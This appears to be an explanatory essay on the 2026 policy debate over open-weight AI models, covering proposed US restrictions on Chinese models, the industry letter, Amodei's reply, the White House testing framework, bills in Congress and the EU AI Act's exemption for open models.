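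The Entity List is a poor tool for this purpose because it mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company. An American company that downloads K3 receives something from Moonshot and may send nothing back. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* called the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling".

Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. This would have affected K3 much more, because most users need a hosting company to run it, and large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement to offer it. The ban would have had little effect on GLM-5.3-Flash, because its MIT licence has no such condition.

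After an outcry from technology companies, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

### The industry letter

The companies made their case in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About two dozen companies and groups signed at first, according to Global Times' *GT Voice*, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. As Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes, the letter doesn't mention China, although the models officials wanted to restrict were Chinese.

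The signatories argued that open weights give more people access to AI, since a business can build on an existing model without paying frontier prices for every task. A hospital, for example, doesn't need GPT-6 Astra to sort 10,000 appointment letters a day. This argument is hard to dispute, but it mainly supports publishing moderately capable models. The signatories themselves recommended "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

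They also argued that open weights increase competition among developers and among companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. This is usually true, though a licence like K3's can limit competition between hosts.

Their argument about customer control is stronger. A company with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and avoid depending on a single supplier. American and foreign customers had experienced the risk of such dependence six weeks earlier, when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight.

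The argument about safety is the weakest. The signatories admitted that, after release, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that many people can find and fix the flaws in an open model, as they do with open-source software. But nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading K3's 2.8 trillion weights the way a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, so outsiders have to discover it by testing.

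The signatories also favoured protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". But their admission about control is a good reason to test an open-weight model before release, without waiting for evidence of harm.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

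He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not prevent this, since China could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban would also do little to stop this, because the attackers are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

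Amodei also wanted the United States to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

The two sides agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted much of what the signatories wrote about access, competition and customer control. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique but supported targeted legal action against unlawful copying. The administration similarly distinguished ordinary distillation from large operations that use fraudulent accounts, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

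Amodei and the signatories disagreed about safety. Amodei did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and he expected attackers to have the advantage in biology. He wanted testing to settle such questions before each release. The signatories praised testing but did not ask for it to be required.

The same testing rule could be harder for open models to pass than closed ones, depending on what the test requires. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, and its developer's filters block 99.9% of attempts to get it to do so. The model might pass as a closed service. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the testers have to assume that someone will remove the filters, so the same model fails. Unless researchers find safeguards that survive publication, mandatory testing could become a ban on publishing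 any model above a certain level of ability, and an AGI in the usual broad sense would almost certainly be above that level.

Amodei accepted that the result could be different. He mentioned research on ways to make open-weight models safer and wrote that tests should show whether the risk can be reduced. This is a reasonable position, but a company that depends on open models would want to know who decides what counts as passing.

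### Who gains from open weights

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position.

| Company | Commercial interest | The July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells more chips when more people run their own models | Signed |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Earn money by hosting open models, but also own stakes in closed developers | Signed |
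| DoorDash | Saves money by using cheap models, including Chinese ones | Signed |
| OpenAI and Google | Mostly sell access to closed models, and also publish some weaker ones | Signed after initially holding back |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Did not sign |

OpenAI was an unusual signatory. Shortly before the letter, it and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Both companies were preparing to go public, and cheap open models could reduce their profits. OpenAI also wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but the letter didn't rule that out, so OpenAI could sign it without giving up much.

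David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models as a category, which is compatible with the Times report. Chip controls, for example, would hinder Moonshot without banning open-weight models.

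Just Security went further and described Anthropic's policy on distillation as an indirect way to eliminate its main open competitors. The policy could have that effect, but in his statement Amodei asks the government to deter large-scale distillation, not to ban the resulting models.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wants stricter rules for itself too. It supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of frontier models every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without this requirement. But Anthropic can afford such tests more easily than a start-up can, so its support doesn't establish its motive. Nearly everyone took the side that suited their business, so neither side's position is good evidence about how dangerous open weights are.

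### The White House testing framework

During this argument, the White House was finishing a framework for testing frontier models. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Companies could choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported.

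Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it.

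News reports differ on which open-weight models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for models made by US companies. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese open-weight models would also escape testing. Both reports can be right if the framework applies only to closed models, since it would then exempt open-weight models from every country. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as K3.

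All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later.

Under the exemption, a company is asked to let the government test a powerful model before selling access to it, but not before publishing its weights. Yet if something went wrong, only a company that sold access could withdraw its model. Under the reported definition, Meta's Muse Spark Open was exempt when Meta published it in October.

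One argument for the exemption was that open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. By the time an open model reached a given level of hacking ability, the government could already have tested a closed model at that level and warned the companies at risk. But this works only while open models are behind, and testing Claude can't reveal a hidden flaw in a model from Meta.

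The framework gave the letter's signatories most of what they wanted. Amodei got testing, but it was voluntary and applied only to closed models like his own. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a formal regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Bessent proposed giving companies a say in safety reviews through an independent body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

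### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without limiting their release. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. According to Evans (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to using American open models. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for security risks, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones.

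Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the bill's supporters of double standards because only foreign models would face this scrutiny. The criticism is fair on safety, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it is American. The published comparisons could still be useful to a company choosing a model.

After the subcommittee, the bill still needed the approval of the full committee, the House, the Senate and the president. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

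The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would do more to regulate powerful models. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These duties would depend on what a system can do. The bill came from a larger package that would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. In September, its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

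Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. The audit requirement would matter a great deal for a developer that kept an AGI in-house to speed up its own research.

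Congress was closer to agreement on chips. Leaders of both parties supported using the annual defence bill to restrict chip exports to China. One proposal, similar to the first of Amodei's three measures, would permanently ban Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The ban would affect open and closed Chinese models alike, because both need chips for training.

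The administration also looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. In November it considered requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use such models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which cited Reuters. Airbnb, one likely target, replied that it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through American providers. Officials had still not punished any Chinese AI companies, so Uren's forecast about the Entity List had not come true.

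### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act also treats open models more leniently. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both requirements if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data.

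This relief ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

K3 is probably over the limit of 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use, and K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, which makes about 624 billion calculations per token. At that rate K3 would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens, and developers of the largest models commonly train on that much text or more. Even if it is under the limit, its licence might disqualify it from the exemption.

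The American framework, by contrast, exempts open-weight models no matter how capable they are. The EU's approach makes more sense if the aim is to prevent serious harm, since its exemption ends when a model becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model that is very good at biology could stay below the limit. The EU also relies largely on developers to test their own models and doesn't require them to get its approval before publishing.

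### Testing weights published abroad

If the United States required every sufficiently capable model to pass a test before release, a company in Beijing could still publish an untested model's weights. American officials couldn't delete the files, and even if they forced Hugging Face to remove them, people could download copies from a foreign website. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concluded that open weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

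The government would have much more power over American companies. It could forbid cloud companies to host an untested model and fine businesses that used one. Just Security proposes a similar rule, under which a model could enter the American market only after passing testing. Testers wouldn't need the developer's help, because they could download the weights, as NIST's analysis of K3 suggests.

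How much this would help depends on where the danger comes from. Market rules can protect people from flaws in a model they use themselves, but not from criminals who use a model that works well. Suppose 5,000 American organisations, including ten criminal gangs, are running an untested model. The government bans it, and everyone except the gangs deletes it. The ban removes nearly all of the danger if the problem was a hidden flaw that leaks customers' data, but almost none if the problem was that the gangs would use the model to attack hospitals.

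A rule could also persuade some foreign developers to take the test before publishing. If Moonshot earned $200 million a year from American customers and hosting companies, and a 30-day test cost it $15 million in delayed sales, it would probably take the test. A developer with no American customers would not have that reason, and it would not worry about a fine unless it had property in a country that would collect the fine.

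China's government has the most power over Chinese developers. Just Security notes that developers already have to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and show that it meets China's content rules, before offering it to the public there. China could add tests for hacking and biology to this process and apply them to published weights. It has its own reasons to do so, since a Chinese hospital is as exposed as an American one to misuse of a dangerous model that anyone can download. Uren doubted that a government so fond of control would let companies publish models with strong hacking abilities for much longer.

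Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation might be possible, especially against biological weapons. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so there are few to supervise. If the United States and China both required tests before release, their rules would cover most of the companies likely to build an AGI in the next few years. The two countries would have to agree before one of those companies published an AGI's weights, because copies already downloaded couldn't be recalled if the model later failed a test.
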